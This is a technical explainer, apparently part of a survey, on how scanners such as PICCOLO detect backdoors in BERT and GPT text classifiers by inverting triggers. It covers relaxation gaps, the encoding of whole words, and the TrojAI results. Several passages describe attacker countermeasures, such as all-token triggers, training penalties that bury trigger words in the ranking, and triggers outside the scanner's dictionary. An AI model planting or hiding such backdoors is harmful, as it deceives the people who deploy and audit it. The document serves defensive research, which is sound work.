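In the four-token vocabulary from the previous section, equal weights on "film" (2, 0) and "plot" (0, 2) give (1, 1), which is exactly the embedding of "acting". The model therefore processes the blend as it would process "acting". But the largest-weight rule uses the weights, not the blended embedding, so it returns "film" or "plot".

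A token's weight is more informative when it is close to 1. If one token has 99% of the weight, the mixture must lie close to that token's embedding, however the search distributes the remaining 1%. But if thousands of tokens share the weight and the largest has 2%, the ranking may be almost useless for identifying the trigger. The entropy penalty in ASCC and the low temperatures in GBDA reduce this ambiguity by favouring concentrated weights, but they don't ensure that the weight ends up on the right token.

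### A vocabulary of three tokens

A gradient search can miss a trigger even when the trigger has the lowest loss of any possible input. Take a made-up vocabulary of three tokens with the embeddings $a=(1,0)$, $b=(-1,0)$ and $c=(0,3)$, where $c$ is the attacker's trigger. The model's score for the target label at a point $e$ is

$$s(e)=\max\big(4-10\lVert e\rVert^2,\;\;6-10\lVert e-c\rVert^2\big),$$

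and a sigmoid turns this score into a probability, $p=1/(1+\exp(-s))$. The score has two hills. The higher one, at $c$, is the backdoor. The lower one is at the origin, where there is no token, so training on real text would give the model no reason to remove it.

| Input | Embedding | Score | Probability of target | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $a$ | (1, 0) | −6 | 0.002 | 6.0 |
| $b$ | (−1, 0) | −6 | 0.002 | 6.0 |
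| $c$ | (0, 3) | 6 | 0.998 | 0.002 |
| Half $a$, half $b$ | (0, 0) | 4 | 0.982 | 0.02 |
| One third of each | (0, 1) | −6 | 0.002 | 6.0 |

The search starts from equal weights, which put the mixture at (0, 1). The score there is the larger of 6 − 40 = −34, from the hill at $c$, and 4 − 10 = −6, from the hill at the origin, so only the hill at the origin affects the gradient. The gradient of the loss is about (0, 20). Its dot product with each embedding is 0 for $a$, 0 for $b$ and 60 for $c$, with a weighted average of 20. Descent raises the weight of tokens below the average, so $a$ and $b$ gain weight and $c$ loses it. At a temperature of 1, a single step of size 0.1 cuts the weight of $c$ from 0.33 to 0.06 and the loss from 6.0 to 0.03. Further steps bring the mixture to the midpoint of $a$ and $b$, where the loss is about 0.02.

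No projection rule recovers the trigger, $c$, from this relaxed solution. The tokens $a$ and $b$ have the largest weights, about 0.5 each, and their embeddings are the nearest to the solution, at a distance of 1 compared with 3 for $c$. A defender who keeps the top two candidates tests $a$ and $b$, finds a loss of 6.0 for each, and misses the trigger. The relaxation gap is almost 6. If $a$ and $b$ split the remaining weight equally, the search would reach $c$ only if $c$ started with a weight above 0.49. Equal starting weights over BERT's vocabulary give each token about 0.00003.

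Removing $c$ from the vocabulary and its hill from the score leaves a clean model with two harmless tokens. With equal weights, the search starts at the origin, where the loss is 0.02, the same as in the backdoored model. A defender who applies a threshold of 0.1 to the relaxed loss reports a backdoor in both models, and the spurious trigger in the clean model is a blend of tokens that nobody could type. If the defender applies the threshold after projection instead, they report no backdoor in either model.

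### The trigger "immensity"

Something similar happened in a real classifier, the TrojAI model with the trigger "immensity" (model #231 in round 6). The free vector flipped all 20 sentences, but its nearest word, "lankan", flipped only 5. In a two-label model, each sentence that doesn't flip adds at least 0.69 to the sum in the inversion loss, so the other 15 alone put the loss for "lankan" above 0.5.

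The token search with GBDA got closer. It found "im", "van" and "duty" instead of "im", "men" and "sity", but their attack success rate (ASR) of 0.7 was too low for the scanner to report a backdoor.

Liu and colleagues tracked the weights during this search and found them nearly the same in all three positions, with large weights on "im", "van" and "duty". The relaxation gives every position its own weights, and nothing links "im" in one position to "men" in the next. The positions probably also receive similar gradients early on, so a token that seems useful in one seems useful in the others. PICCOLO avoids this by weighting whole words, so the three pieces of "immensity" gain or lose weight together.

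### Three causes of error

Some errors are artefacts of mixtures, in which the input works only because it isn't text. The vector behind "lankan" is one example, and the midpoint of $a$ and $b$ is another. Artefacts have a large relaxation gap, so a defender can expose them by recomputing the loss after projection. Without that check, artefacts cause false alarms in clean models. But the check can't recover a missed trigger, because the search has already ended in the wrong place.

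A scanner can also avoid projection. One version of Li and colleagues' detector searches over free vectors and never converts them to text. It penalizes vectors that merely imitate the ordinary features of the target class, and it reports whether there is a backdoor and which label the backdoor targets, but not the trigger. Another version, which searches over real tokens, detected slightly more backdoors. Li and colleagues suspect this is because nothing forces the free vectors to correspond to real tokens.

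Even if models handled every token mixture sensibly, the search could still get stuck in poor local optima among real tokens. UAT has no relaxation gap, because it computes every loss on real text. Yet when Shen and colleagues ran it on a backdoored and a clean sentiment model, they could not tell the models apart by their final losses. Testing only one candidate per step probably contributed, but a multi-token trigger is also hard to find by replacing one token at a time. If two of its three tokens do little without the third, no single replacement lowers the loss much until the other two are in place.

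An attacker can deliberately make trigger inversion harder. The SOS attack trains the model to respond only when every token of the trigger is present, so a partly correct guess does not lower the loss. Shen and colleagues found that their scanner, dynamic bound-scaling, separated backdoored from clean models much less clearly under this attack than under two others.

Inversion is also difficult when an attacker plants a backdoor in a general language model before anyone adapts it to a task. The trigger then pushes the model's internal output towards a fixed vector rather than a label. In *LMSanitator*, Wei, Meng and colleagues (2023) found that PICCOLO and dynamic bound-scaling had difficulty converging on such models. When they plotted PICCOLO's loss around a solution, the low region was small and surrounded by peaks. Their method searches for the attacker's output vector instead of the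 trigger. That vector is continuous, so it never has to be turned back into text. The method classified 92.8% of 960 models correctly.

Measures against artefacts can make the problem of local optima worse. Forcing the weights onto single tokens removes the blends but leaves a rougher loss surface. Dynamic bound-scaling therefore both lowers and raises the temperature. In tests, it mainly gave false alarms when the temperature was never lowered, and it missed more triggers when the temperature was never raised.

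The remaining cause is that the defender doesn't know how long the trigger is. Shen and colleagues always searched with ten positions, although some TrojAI triggers are much shorter and others much longer. If the search has too few positions, it can find at most part of the trigger, and that part may have little effect.

Using too many positions causes a different problem. If the vocabulary includes a token that has no effect on the output (a padding token comes close), lengthening the fragment can never raise the lowest possible loss, even for a clean model. Image scanners handle unknown trigger size by starting with a large trigger and gradually shrinking it. Liu and colleagues note that this is harder to do with gradients in text.

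Extra positions also make the weights harder to turn back into words. A three-token trigger can start at eight of ten positions, and a soft solution can blend several of these placements, giving weight to both "im" and "men" at the same position. Long triggers that form a meaningful sentence are difficult to recover because the transformer represents their words in combination. Liu and colleagues consider it unlikely that inverting the tokens individually would recover such a phrase.

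The relaxation gap can be small even when the search uses the wrong trigger length. A search with too many positions can end on real tokens whose loss is as low after projection as before, but which are unrelated to the attacker's trigger.

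## How does PICCOLO search over whole words?

PICCOLO gives each word in a dictionary of about 7,000 a single weight that applies to all of the word's tokens at once, which rules out fragments like "im", "van" and "duty". Liu and colleagues use the search to rank the dictionary, since they do not expect it to return the attacker's exact phrase. They then test the highest-ranked words on the model, so a low loss on a blend of words never counts as evidence by itself.

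### From one word to seven tokens

The method needs a differentiable substitute for the tokeniser as well as for the embedding lookup. Liu and colleagues build a word-to-token matrix in advance, with one row per dictionary word. The longest words in the dictionary have seven tokens, so every row has seven slots. For each word, the procedure is:

1. Look up the word's token ids.
2. If there are fewer than seven, fill the first slots with the padding token, which carries no meaning.
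3. Put the word's own tokens in the remaining slots, in order.

| Word | Slot 1 | Slot 2 | Slot 3 | Slot 4 | Slot 5 | Slot 6 | Slot 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| way | pad | pad | pad | pad | pad | pad | way |
| immensity | pad | pad | pad | pad | im | men | sity |

Each cell is a one-hot vector with 30,522 entries. "Way" is word 6,746 in the dictionary and token 2126 in BERT, so the last cell of row 6,746 has its 1 in position 2126.

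Write $x$ for the word vector, a list of 7,000 weights, $W$ for the word-to-token matrix and $M$ for the embedding table. The product $xWM$ is a block of seven embeddings, and the one in slot $j$ is

$$v_j=\sum_{i=1}^{7000}x_i\,e_{t(i,j)},\qquad j=1,\dots,7,$$

where $t(i,j)$ is the token in slot $j$ of word $i$. When $x$ is one-hot for "immensity", the result is four padding embeddings followed by the exact embeddings of "im", "men" and "sity". When $x$ gives "immensity" a weight of 0.3, the word contributes 0.3 of "im" to slot 5, 0.3 of "men" to slot 6 and 0.3 of "sity" to slot 7. The search has no way to change one of these contributions without the other two.

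The gradient for a word also depends on all its tokens. If $g_j$ is the gradient of the loss at slot $j$, then

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial x_i}=\sum_{j=1}^{7}e_{t(i,j)}^{\top}\,g_j,$$

which is the sum of the scores that the word's seven tokens would have received separately. Take some invented scores, where lower is better and padding scores 0. In slot 5, "im" scores −0.6. In slot 6, "men" scores −0.1 and "van" −0.3. In slot 7, "sity" scores −0.1 and "duty" −0.4. A search with separate weights for each slot favours "im", "van" and "duty", because each has the best score in its own slot. A word search compares −0.8 for "immensity" with −0.4 for the single word "duty", and favours the trigger.

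Liu and colleagues observed this on model #231, where the token search had failed. With the word encoding, "im", "men" and "sity" each became prominent in its own slot, and all three grew at the same rate.

The PICCOLO paper describes the transformed model as equivalent to the original, assuming that padding does not affect the output. This is probably close to true but not exact, because a padding token still takes up a position. The paper also describes passing the sentence's own words through the same matrices, which turns a 20-word review into 140 tokens, most of them padding.

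PICCOLO's encoding still has the problems of relaxation. A word vector with half its weight on "immensity" and half on "way" puts a blend of "im" and padding in slot 5, and a blend of "sity" and "way" in slot 7. Different weightings can also produce the same input. The seven embeddings have 7 × 768 = 5,376 coordinates, so even if the weights must sum to 1, they can change in at least 7,000 − 5,377 = 1,623 independent directions without affecting the model. The real number is probably much higher, because few words are long enough to put anything but padding in the early slots, but it is still well below the 29,753 directions for a single soft token.

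### Letting the weights grow

GBDA's softmax makes the weights sum to 1 at every step, which Liu and colleagues found too restrictive. One word's weight can grow only if the others shrink, and they report that this kept the real trigger words from reaching large values. PICCOLO instead gives each word an unrestricted number $z_i$ and computes

$$x_i=\frac{\tanh(z_i)+1}{2}.$$

This keeps every weight between 0 and 1 but puts no limit on their total. A $z_i$ of −2 gives a weight of about 0.02, 0 gives 0.5, and 2 gives about 0.98. One word's weight can therefore rise from about 0.02 to about 0.98 without changing the others.

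Every 30 epochs, PICCOLO divides the weights by their total so that they sum to 1 again. An epoch here is one pass over the defender's clean sentences. Liu and colleagues call this delayed normalisation. Their example is model #47 from TrojAI round 6, whose trigger is "supposing knowingly screaming immune fixer stances". The word "immune" stood out from the other words they plotted when they used delayed normalisation, but not when they normalised at every epoch.

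Between normalisations, the word vector is not a probability distribution, so the search can leave the convex hull. If the weights add up to $S$, the model receives $S$ times a weighted average of embeddings. In the earlier four-token vocabulary, weights of 0.9 on "film" (2, 0) and 0.8 on "plot" (0, 2) give (1.8, 1.6). This point is well outside the hull, whose edge between those two tokens lies on the line where the coordinates add up to 2. Normalising divides both weights by 1.7 and brings the point back to about (1.06, 0.94), where the loss may be quite different.

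With 7,000 words, the total weight can become large without any one word standing out, since 7,000 weights of 0.001 add up to 7. Delayed normalisation therefore lets the search spend some time outside the hull to get a better ranking. That would be a bad tradeoff for a scanner that put a threshold on the relaxed loss, but it is acceptable in PICCOLO, which discards the loss and keeps only the order of the words.

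### The four parts of the loss

For each supposed target label $y$, PICCOLO minimises a weighted sum of four terms:

$$1\cdot L_{\text{inv}}\;-\;0.2\;r\cdot I_y\;+\;w_3\sum_i x_i\;+\;0.5\;L_{\text{clean}}.$$

The first is the inversion loss, which rewards words that push the clean sentences towards $y$.

In the second term, $r$ is the summary vector that the transformer passes to the final classifier (the CLS embedding in BERT), and $I_y$ lists how much each of the vector's 768 numbers matters to the score for label $y$. A trigger word should produce large values in the numbers that matter most, so the search rewards a large dot product between $r$ and $I_y$. The paper's formula has a plus sign before this term, which would penalise a large dot product during minimisation. The minus sign used here matches the paper's explanation of the formula.

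The third term penalises the total weight, but only when too many words have large weights. In the formula, $w_3$ is 0.1 if more than two weights exceed 0.5, and 0 otherwise, while the text describes reducing the weights until only one exceeds 0.5. Either version is meant to avoid dozens of words with weights close to 1 and no way to choose among them. The slope of the tanh function, $2x_i(1-x_i)$, helps because it makes the penalty push a weight of 0.5 about five times as hard as one of 0.95, so words with intermediate weights fall faster than strong candidates. The penalty does not control thousands of very small weights, which only the normalisation limits.

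$L_{\text{clean}}$ requires a second model, trained on the same data set, that the defender knows to be clean. It is the cross-entropy between that model's output and the sentence's original label, so it penalises words that also flip the clean model's prediction. This is useful in sentiment analysis, where a word like "awful" pushes almost any classifier towards "negative". The injected trigger should have little effect on the clean model.

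Liu and colleagues make this last term optional because a clean model may not be available. Their ablation study did not test the scanner without this term, so its contribution to their results is unknown.

### Running the search and testing the words

PICCOLO inserts two word vectors side by side, which gives it 14 token slots, and runs for 100 epochs with a learning rate of 0.5. It runs once with the vectors at the beginning of each sentence and once with them at the end, because some TrojAI triggers work in only one half of the input. The exact placement made little difference to accuracy on the round 6 test set. The default placement gave 0.917 for DistilBERT and 0.896 for GPT, and random positions in the first and last quarters gave 0.904 for both. Random positions anywhere in the two halves gave 0.875 for DistilBERT and 0.896 for GPT.

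At the end of a run, PICCOLO takes the words with the largest weights in each vector, 10 for DistilBERT and 20 for GPT, for a total of 20 or 40 candidates. It inserts each word and each pair of words into the clean sentences and measures the ASR. If the ASR for any word or pair exceeds 0.9, PICCOLO reports a backdoor. With 20 sentences, a word or pair has to flip at least 19, since 18 out of 20 is exactly 0.9.

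This check takes little compute. Twenty words make 190 unordered pairs, which together with the 20 single words give 210 fragments to test and 4,200 runs of the model. The 40 candidates for GPT make 820 fragments and 16,400 runs. Because the fragments consist of whole words, the tokeniser should split them into the same tokens that the search used. It might split a sequence of separately chosen tokens differently.

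A defender could find any single-word trigger in a dictionary of 7,000 words without gradients, by trying every word. Testing each word on 20 sentences takes 140,000 runs for each label and position. One gradient search is much faster, with 2,000 forward runs and as many backward ones. Testing all of the roughly 49 million ordered pairs of words would take nearly a billion runs, so the gradient search is most valuable for phrases, where it can pick out a few relevant words even if none of them works alone.

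The ASR check is weakest on trigger phrases. Model #22 in round 6 has the trigger "discern knew regardlessly commentator ceaseless judgements belief", and no single word or pair from it has a high ASR. The three words "discern belief commentator" have a high ASR together, but PICCOLO ranked "commentator" only 330th. Testing every ordered triple from the top 330 words would require about 36 million tests. A beam search, which extends the best single word, also fails because "discern" is not the best single word. When no word or pair passes the ASR check, PICCOLO separately tests whether the model is unusually sensitive to one of the candidates.

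### Removing parts of the method

Liu and colleagues measured the value of the word encoding and the optimiser by removing each from the full scanner. They used the round 6 test set, which has 240 clean and 240 backdoored models.

| Version | False positives | False negatives | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full PICCOLO | 18 | 27 | 0.907 |
| Tokens instead of words | 41 | 46 | 0.819 |
| Gumbel-softmax instead of tanh and delayed normalisation | 42 | 66 | 0.776 |

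Without the word encoding, both kinds of error roughly doubled. Liu and colleagues attribute the extra missed triggers to local optima, as with "immensity", and the extra false alarms to lists of tokens that form no word but can still flip a clean model's prediction. The explanation for false alarms fits both architectures, since they rose from 6 to 15 among the DistilBERT models and from 12 to 26 among the GPT models. The local optima explanation fits only DistilBERT, where missed triggers rose from 14 to 33. Among the GPT models, the scanner missed 13 triggers with either encoding. Some of the GPT detections made without the word encoding may be less sound than they look, because a backdoored model counts as detected whichever fragment sets off the alarm. A token search that flags more clean models for meaningless fragments probably flags some backdoored ones for the same reason.

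The optimiser made a larger difference, mainly in missed triggers. But this comparison changed both the function that bounds the weights and the timing of the normalisation, so it can't show which matters more. Changing the optimiser also more than doubled the false alarms, which the argument about restricted trigger words does not explain. In both comparisons, the decision thresholds probably suited the full method best, which would exaggerate the differences somewhat.

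Another comparison covers models whose triggers contain a word made of several tokens. In round 5, GBDA missed 197 of the 357 such models, and PICCOLO detected 160 of those 197. In round 6, GBDA missed 70 of 187, and PICCOLO detected 59 of those 70. These results are consistent with the case for searching over whole words, but PICCOLO differs from GBDA in more than its encoding, and the figures leave out any models that GBDA detected and PICCOLO missed.

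### How highly the trigger words ranked

A scanner can classify a model correctly even when it recovers the wrong trigger words, so Liu and colleagues also checked where the true trigger words ranked. They used the 24 backdoored models in the round 6 training set, 12 for each architecture. If a trigger had several words, they counted only the best-ranked word.

| Best rank of a trigger word | PICCOLO, DistilBERT | GBDA, DistilBERT | PICCOLO, GPT | GBDA, GPT |
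|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–10 | 10 | 1 | 6 | 3 |
| 11–20 | 1 | 2 | 4 | 0 |
| 21–100 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| Over 100 | 1 | 8 | 0 | 8 |
| Worst case | 2,550 | 8,022 | 69 | 941 |

PICCOLO placed a trigger word in its top 20 for 21 of the 24 models, compared with 6 for GBDA. Chance can't account for this, because a random ordering of 7,000 words would put a given word in the top ten once in 700 tries, and at least one of six given words about once in 117. The weights therefore carry information about the trigger, even though they could change in many directions without affecting the loss.

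The comparison somewhat favours PICCOLO, because GBDA has to rank all of BERT's vocabulary, which is more than four times as many entries as PICCOLO ranks. Ranking one trigger word near the top is also much less than recovering the whole trigger, since the other five words of a six-word phrase could be anywhere in the list.

The words PICCOLO recovers are harder to interpret when the trigger has no fixed wording. Liu and colleagues credit PICCOLO's success against Hidden Killer, an attack that uses sentence structure as its trigger, to finding telltale phrases such as "when you". *CLIBE* (2024), which proposes a detector for such triggers, later tested PICCOLO and found that the words it recovered often differed from the expected phrases. *CLIBE* attributes much of the outcome to luck in the choice of clean sentences. The search works well only if the phrase happens to flip most of the defender's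 sentences, and a random sample seldom meets that condition.

An attacker who knows about PICCOLO could also try to push the trigger words down the ranking. Liu and colleagues simulated this by adding a penalty to the poisoned training that grew with the weight the search gave the trigger words. They trained ten models at each penalty strength. For phrase triggers, the ASR was 0.86 with the weakest penalty, and PICCOLO detected all ten models. A stronger penalty reduced the ASR to 0.81 and detection to eight out of ten, and the strongest reduced them to 0.69 and seven. Hiding the trigger from the search in this way made the backdoor less reliable.

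### Triggers outside the dictionary

An attacker can more easily choose a word that is missing from PICCOLO's dictionary. Liu and colleagues tested this with two larger dictionaries, of 14,000 and 21,000 words. They planted triggers in 80 models using words that were in the 14,000-word dictionary but not the original, and in another 80 using words found only in the 21,000-word dictionary. Half of the triggers in each group were single words and half were phrases. The table gives the share of these models that PICCOLO detected.

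| Dictionary used in the scan | Triggers added at 14,000 words | Triggers added at 21,000 words |
|---|---|---|
| 7,000 words | 0.58 | 0.53 |
| 14,000 words | 0.83 | 0.52 |
| 21,000 words | 0.85 | 0.87 |

Whenever the dictionary includes the trigger words, PICCOLO's detection rate recovers almost to the 0.89 it achieved on the backdoored models in the round 6 test set. Without them, it still detects about half of the backdoored models. False alarms can't explain most of these detections, since PICCOLO flagged only 7.5% of the clean models in round 6. The dictionary may contain other forms of the trigger word, or words that share some of its tokens, and the backdoor may respond to those.

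All 160 models in this experiment were backdoored, so it measured missed triggers but not false alarms. A dictionary three times as large also gives the search three times as many words that could flip a clean model's predictions, and we can't tell from this experiment how much that affects the false alarm rate.

Liu and colleagues stopped at 21,000 words because they ran out of GPU memory, but this limit looks avoidable. Stored in full at four bytes per number, the word-to-token matrix would take about 6 gigabytes for 7,000 words and 18 for 21,000, and nearly all its entries are zeros. Neither this matrix nor the embedding table changes during the search, so the scanner could multiply them once and keep only the product, which would take less than half a gigabyte for 21,000 words.

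PICCOLO's dictionary of 7,000 words, which Liu and colleagues describe as common, comes from a 2005 study of sentiment analysis by Wilson, Wiebe and Hoffmann. The list behind that study, MPQA's *Subjectivity Lexicon*, contains clues that a text expresses an opinion. Many of these should also affect a clean sentiment classifier, which makes the optional clean model in the loss more important.

*A Study of the Attention Abnormality in Trojaned BERTs* (2022) also used this lexicon to make triggers, taking all the word and phrase triggers for its test models from the neutral words. For TrojAI, Reese and colleagues say only that the team curated its first triggers by hand, but some overlap with the lexicon seems likely. Round 6 triggers include words as unusual as "regardlessly" and "innumerably", and PICCOLO could rank at least one trigger word in each of the 24 models that Liu and colleagues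 examined. If the overlap is large, the accuracy of 0.907 applies to a case where the defender's dictionary happens to suit the attacker's vocabulary.

A real attacker has no reason to use only words in PICCOLO's dictionary. Liu and colleagues note that with enough memory the dictionary could cover every English word, but it would still lack invented strings. For such triggers they suggest returning to the token search, which needs no dictionary, and they treat its accuracy of about 0.82 as a lower bound for the method. That figure comes from the round 6 triggers, so accuracy may differ on other kinds of strings. The token search also raises more false alarms than the word encoding, flagging 41 of 240 clean models instead of 18.

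## How can a scanner judge a model from part of a trigger?

PICCOLO's search often ranks one or two words of a long trigger highly, but those words may flip few sentences on their own. Liu and colleagues therefore added a second test, word discriminativity analysis, for models in which no candidate word or pair has a high ASR. It compares how the model encodes a candidate word's presence with the parts of that encoding that most affect the target label. If the two match closely, PICCOLO reports a backdoor even though the word alone doesn't activate it.

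### Why part of a phrase may not work

Poisoning pairs the target label with the complete trigger phrase, so the model doesn't have to respond to any one word in it. In *A Study of Backdoors in Instruction Fine-tuned Language Models*, Raghuram, Kesidis and Miller (2024) tested this on Flan-T5-small with the trigger "tell me seriously". At the end of a film review, the full phrase had an ASR of 99%, while "seriously" alone had 21%. In an unpoisoned model, the full phrase had an ASR of about 10%, so the single word was only slightly better than no backdoor. Raghuram and colleagues warn that methods that build a trigger one word at a time may work poorly for this reason.

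Other backdoors respond to fragments of their trigger. *The Trigger in the Haystack* (Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues, 2026) tested random subsets of a five-token trigger on language models that generate text. Single tokens activated the backdoor about half the time in Gemma 3 270M, a very small model from Google, but Microsoft's Phi-4-mini was much less sensitive to fragments. The differences followed no clear pattern by model size or fine-tuning method. When part of a trigger is enough to activate a backdoor, an ordinary ASR check on a few recovered words can expose it.

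Model #22 has a seven-word trigger and a much stricter backdoor. PICCOLO ranked the trigger word "belief" first, but "belief" has a high ASR only in longer fragments such as "discern belief commentator", and "commentator" ranked too low for an exhaustive search.

Beam search finds a trigger only if part of it outscores rival fragments at each stage, so it misses this triple when it starts from the best single word. A wider beam keeps several fragments at each stage, but it would still have to keep a pair from the triple. None of those pairs has a high ASR, and with only 20 sentences, many weak fragments will probably tie. The pool of words must also be large enough to include "commentator".

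### From a word to a number

The analysis starts from the CLS embedding, the 768 numbers that BERT passes to its final classifier. Liu and colleagues first tested whether a linear classifier could detect a given word in a sentence from these numbers. They inserted the word at random positions in 2,000 Amazon review sentences and added 2,000 sentences without it. They trained the linear classifier on 3,600 of the embeddings and tested it on the other 400. Across 500 random words, the average test accuracy was above 0.9 with a pre-trained BERT, and results with GPT were similar.

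PICCOLO repeats this on the suspect model for each candidate word $w$. The linear classifier predicts that the word is present when

$$\theta_w\cdot \text{cls}(x)+b>0,$$

where $\text{cls}(x)$ is the CLS embedding of the sentence $x$, and $\theta_w$ is a list of 768 weights. The only labels in this training are "present" and "absent", so the defender can use any large collection of text and doesn't need thousands of labelled reviews.

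The other half of the analysis measures how much each CLS dimension matters to the supposed target label $y$. Let $g_y(c)$ be the final classifier's score for $y$ minus its score for the victim label, before it converts scores to probabilities, when its input is the vector $c$. The procedure is:

1. Run the model on natural sentences and record the lowest and highest value of each dimension.
2. Draw random vectors $c$ from a Gaussian distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 2.
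3. In each vector, set dimension $i$ to five values between its recorded minimum and maximum, leaving the other dimensions fixed.
4. Subtract the lowest resulting $g_y$ from the highest, and average this difference over the random vectors.

The result is the importance of dimension $i$:

$$I_y[i]=\mathbb{E}_c\Big[\max_k g_y(c_{i\to k})-\min_k g_y(c_{i\to k})\Big],$$

where $c_{i\to k}$ is $c$ with dimension $i$ set to $k$. The final score for the word is the dot product

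$$d_w^{\,y}=\theta_w\cdot I_y=\sum_i \theta_w[i]\,I_y[i].$$

PICCOLO reports a backdoor if this exceeds 170 for any candidate.

Suppose that the CLS embedding has only three dimensions, each ranging from −1 to 1, and that $g_y(c)=3c_1+0.5c_2+c_3$. Moving the first dimension across its range changes $g_y$ by 6, the second by 1 and the third by 2, so $I_y=(6,1,2)$. Now compare two candidate words:

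| Word | Weights $\theta_w$ | Dot product with (6, 1, 2) |
|---|---|---|
| A | (2, 0.1, 0.5) | 12 + 0.1 + 1 = 13.1 |
| B | (0.2, 2, −0.5) | 1.2 + 2 − 1 = 2.2 |

The two weight vectors have almost the same length, and the linear classifiers might detect the two words equally well. But the model encodes word A mainly in the dimension that matters most to the target label, and word B mainly in the one that matters least. With a threshold of 10, for example, only word A would count as evidence of a backdoor.

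The published formula has a problem, which is that it measures how much a dimension matters but not in which direction. If the first term of $g_y$ in the example were $-3c_1$, word A would push the model away from the target label. The importance vector would still be (6, 1, 2), because a maximum minus a minimum is never negative, and the word would still score 13.1.

In a model with two labels, swapping target and victim only reverses the sign of $g_y$. Both labels therefore have the same importance vector, and the dot product can't show which one the attacker chose. That information has to come from the search for words that push sentences towards one particular label.

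### Why a backdoor should raise the score

The argument of Liu and colleagues has four steps:

1. A linear classifier can detect a word's presence from the CLS embedding.
2. Poisoning teaches the model to give one label to texts with the trigger and another to the same kind of text without it. If $w$ is part of the trigger, this is nearly the same task as detecting $w$.
3. Models that learn nearly the same task behave similarly, so the weights of the word detector should align with those of the poisoned classifier.
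4. A clean model never learned this task, so its alignment with a candidate word should be weaker.

The experiment with 500 words directly supports the first step, at least on average. The second step is an analogy that leaves out part of the training. A poisoned sentiment model must also give the target label to ordinary, trigger-free texts for which that label is correct. When the trigger has seven words, the model can rely on any of them or on a combination, so it may not detect the word that the search recovers. Liu and colleagues therefore expect alignment for only some of the trigger's words.

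The length of the attacker's training also affects how closely poisoning resembles training a word detector. In *Rethinking Backdoor Detection Evaluation for Language Models*, Yan, Mo and colleagues (2024) stopped training their default models once the ASR reached 70%. PICCOLO detected almost none of those trained on SST-2, a set of film-review sentences, although it had detected 81% of the backdoored sentiment models in TrojAI round 9. A trigger with an ASR close to 70% would fail PICCOLO's 0.9 check even if the search recovered it exactly, so PICCOLO could detect the model only through the dot product. But Yan and colleagues tested the whole scanner, so failures in the word search may explain some of the missed detections.

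The third step is the weakest. Liu and colleagues present it as a hypothesis, and similar behaviour doesn't guarantee similar weights. If two CLS dimensions usually rise and fall together, a detector could put its weight on either one and make almost the same predictions.

A model can also encode a word without using that encoding to choose its output. *LLM Forensics* (2026) reports a related result for language models with a harmless backdoor that switches their output from English to another language. When that language was German, it was easier to detect the trigger from the models' internal features than to control the behaviour through them.

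The fourth step is a prediction about clean models, which can be tested without settling the third.

### Results on TrojAI models

In model #22, the word "belief" had a dot product of 193 for the label "negative", so PICCOLO correctly reported a backdoor. In the clean model #35, the search ranked "ignite" highest, and that word's largest dot product for any label was 119. Liu and colleagues also plotted the scores of the most likely trigger words in the 24 DistilBERT models of the round 6 training set, and reported a clear separation between the 12 backdoored models and the 12 clean ones.

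The full scanner still missed one of those 12 backdoored models. This may be the model whose best-ranked trigger word came 2,550th, since PICCOLO tests only words near the top of the list.

The ablation on the round 6 test set is stronger evidence because it covers 480 models. Without the analysis, accuracy fell from 0.907 to 0.769. Missed backdoors rose from 27 to 95, with 34 more each for DistilBERT and GPT. False alarms fell from 18 to 16.

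If nothing else changed between the two runs, 95 backdoored and 224 clean models reached the dot product because they had no word or pair with an ASR above 0.9. The dot product flagged 68 of these backdoored models and only 2 of the clean ones. Most of PICCOLO's false alarms came from the ASR check, even though it tests real words on real sentences.

It is less certain that the trigger word causes the high score. If poisoning makes the final classifier more sensitive in general, many words could score higher. Computing the dot product for unrelated words in the same backdoored models would help test this, but Liu and colleagues do not report doing so. Their entry for TrojAI round 5 gives some reason to suspect a general effect, because it used a classifier trained on the importance results to improve the entry's score. However, the training and test models in that round shared many triggers,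 which may explain why training on those results helped.

Li and colleagues later tested PICCOLO on Qwen3-0.6B, a small language model from Alibaba, using the trigger "Tell me seriously" and four poisoning set-ups of ten models each. In two of the set-ups, PICCOLO detected 7 and 8 of the ten models and identified the correct target label, but the triggers it returned contained none of the real trigger's tokens. It flagged none of the ten clean models. PICCOLO therefore probably did not detect the poisoned models in these two set-ups by recovering part of the trigger.

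An attack aimed at the analysis gives some support to the original explanation. Liu and colleagues added the trigger's dot product to the poisoning loss so that training would keep it low. For phrase triggers, the ASR was 0.83 with the weakest penalty, and PICCOLO detected all ten models. With the strongest penalty, the ASR fell to 0.67, and PICCOLO still detected nine. Reducing the dot product made the backdoor less reliable, as one would expect if the two were connected.

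### What the threshold depends on

Liu and colleagues chose the threshold of 170 empirically. They suggest interpreting it as the largest dot product between any word and any clean classifier, but no finite set of clean models can establish that maximum. Model #22 exceeded the threshold by only 14%, so a modest change could have reversed the result.

The dot product also depends on the length of $\theta_w$. Doubling $\theta_w$ and $b$ doubles the score without changing any of the word detector's predictions. Longer training can have a similar effect if the detector already separates its training sentences perfectly, so a defender who trains the detectors differently can't assume that 170 is still suitable. Dividing by the lengths of the two vectors would remove this dependence but would also discard information about how strongly the model responds.

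Another weakness is that the procedure measures importance with random vectors, which Liu and colleagues acknowledge may not correspond to any valid sentence. This makes no difference in the three-dimensional example, because changing one dimension has the same effect on a linear classifier wherever the vector starts. With a nonlinear final classifier, some of the measured importance may come from vectors that no text produces. The defender could check this by starting from the CLS embeddings of real sentences, which the procedure already computes to find each dimension's range.

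Even a perfect measurement would not show why a model is sensitive to a word. A clean sentiment classifier should encode "awful" clearly and rely on it heavily, the same pattern that counts as a sign of poisoning in this analysis.

One remedy is to compare each word's score with its normal score. *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (Khilar, 2026) does this with a different measurement. It compares a fine-tuned language model with its base model and calculates how strongly the weight changes in the early layers act on each token. It then counts how many standard deviations this is above the average for the same token in a few clean fine-tuned models. Without that correction, the token rankings from two unrelated clean models had a correlation of 0.78, so a high raw score was weak evidence of a backdoor. After the correction, the top-ranked token was part of the trigger for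 all 14 ordinary backdoors on two model families.

PICCOLO could similarly compare the score of "belief" in model #22 with its scores in several clean classifiers. This would require models the defender may not have, and it would not make the score hard to evade. When Khilar penalised the statistic during poisoning, at every penalty strength the method failed to recover the trigger while the ASR stayed at 100%. Resetting all the weights the method examines to their original values also left an ordinary backdoor with an ASR of 97%, so the changes to those weights carried a trace of the trigger, but the backdoor worked without them.

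## How does dynamic bound-scaling move from a mixture to a single token?

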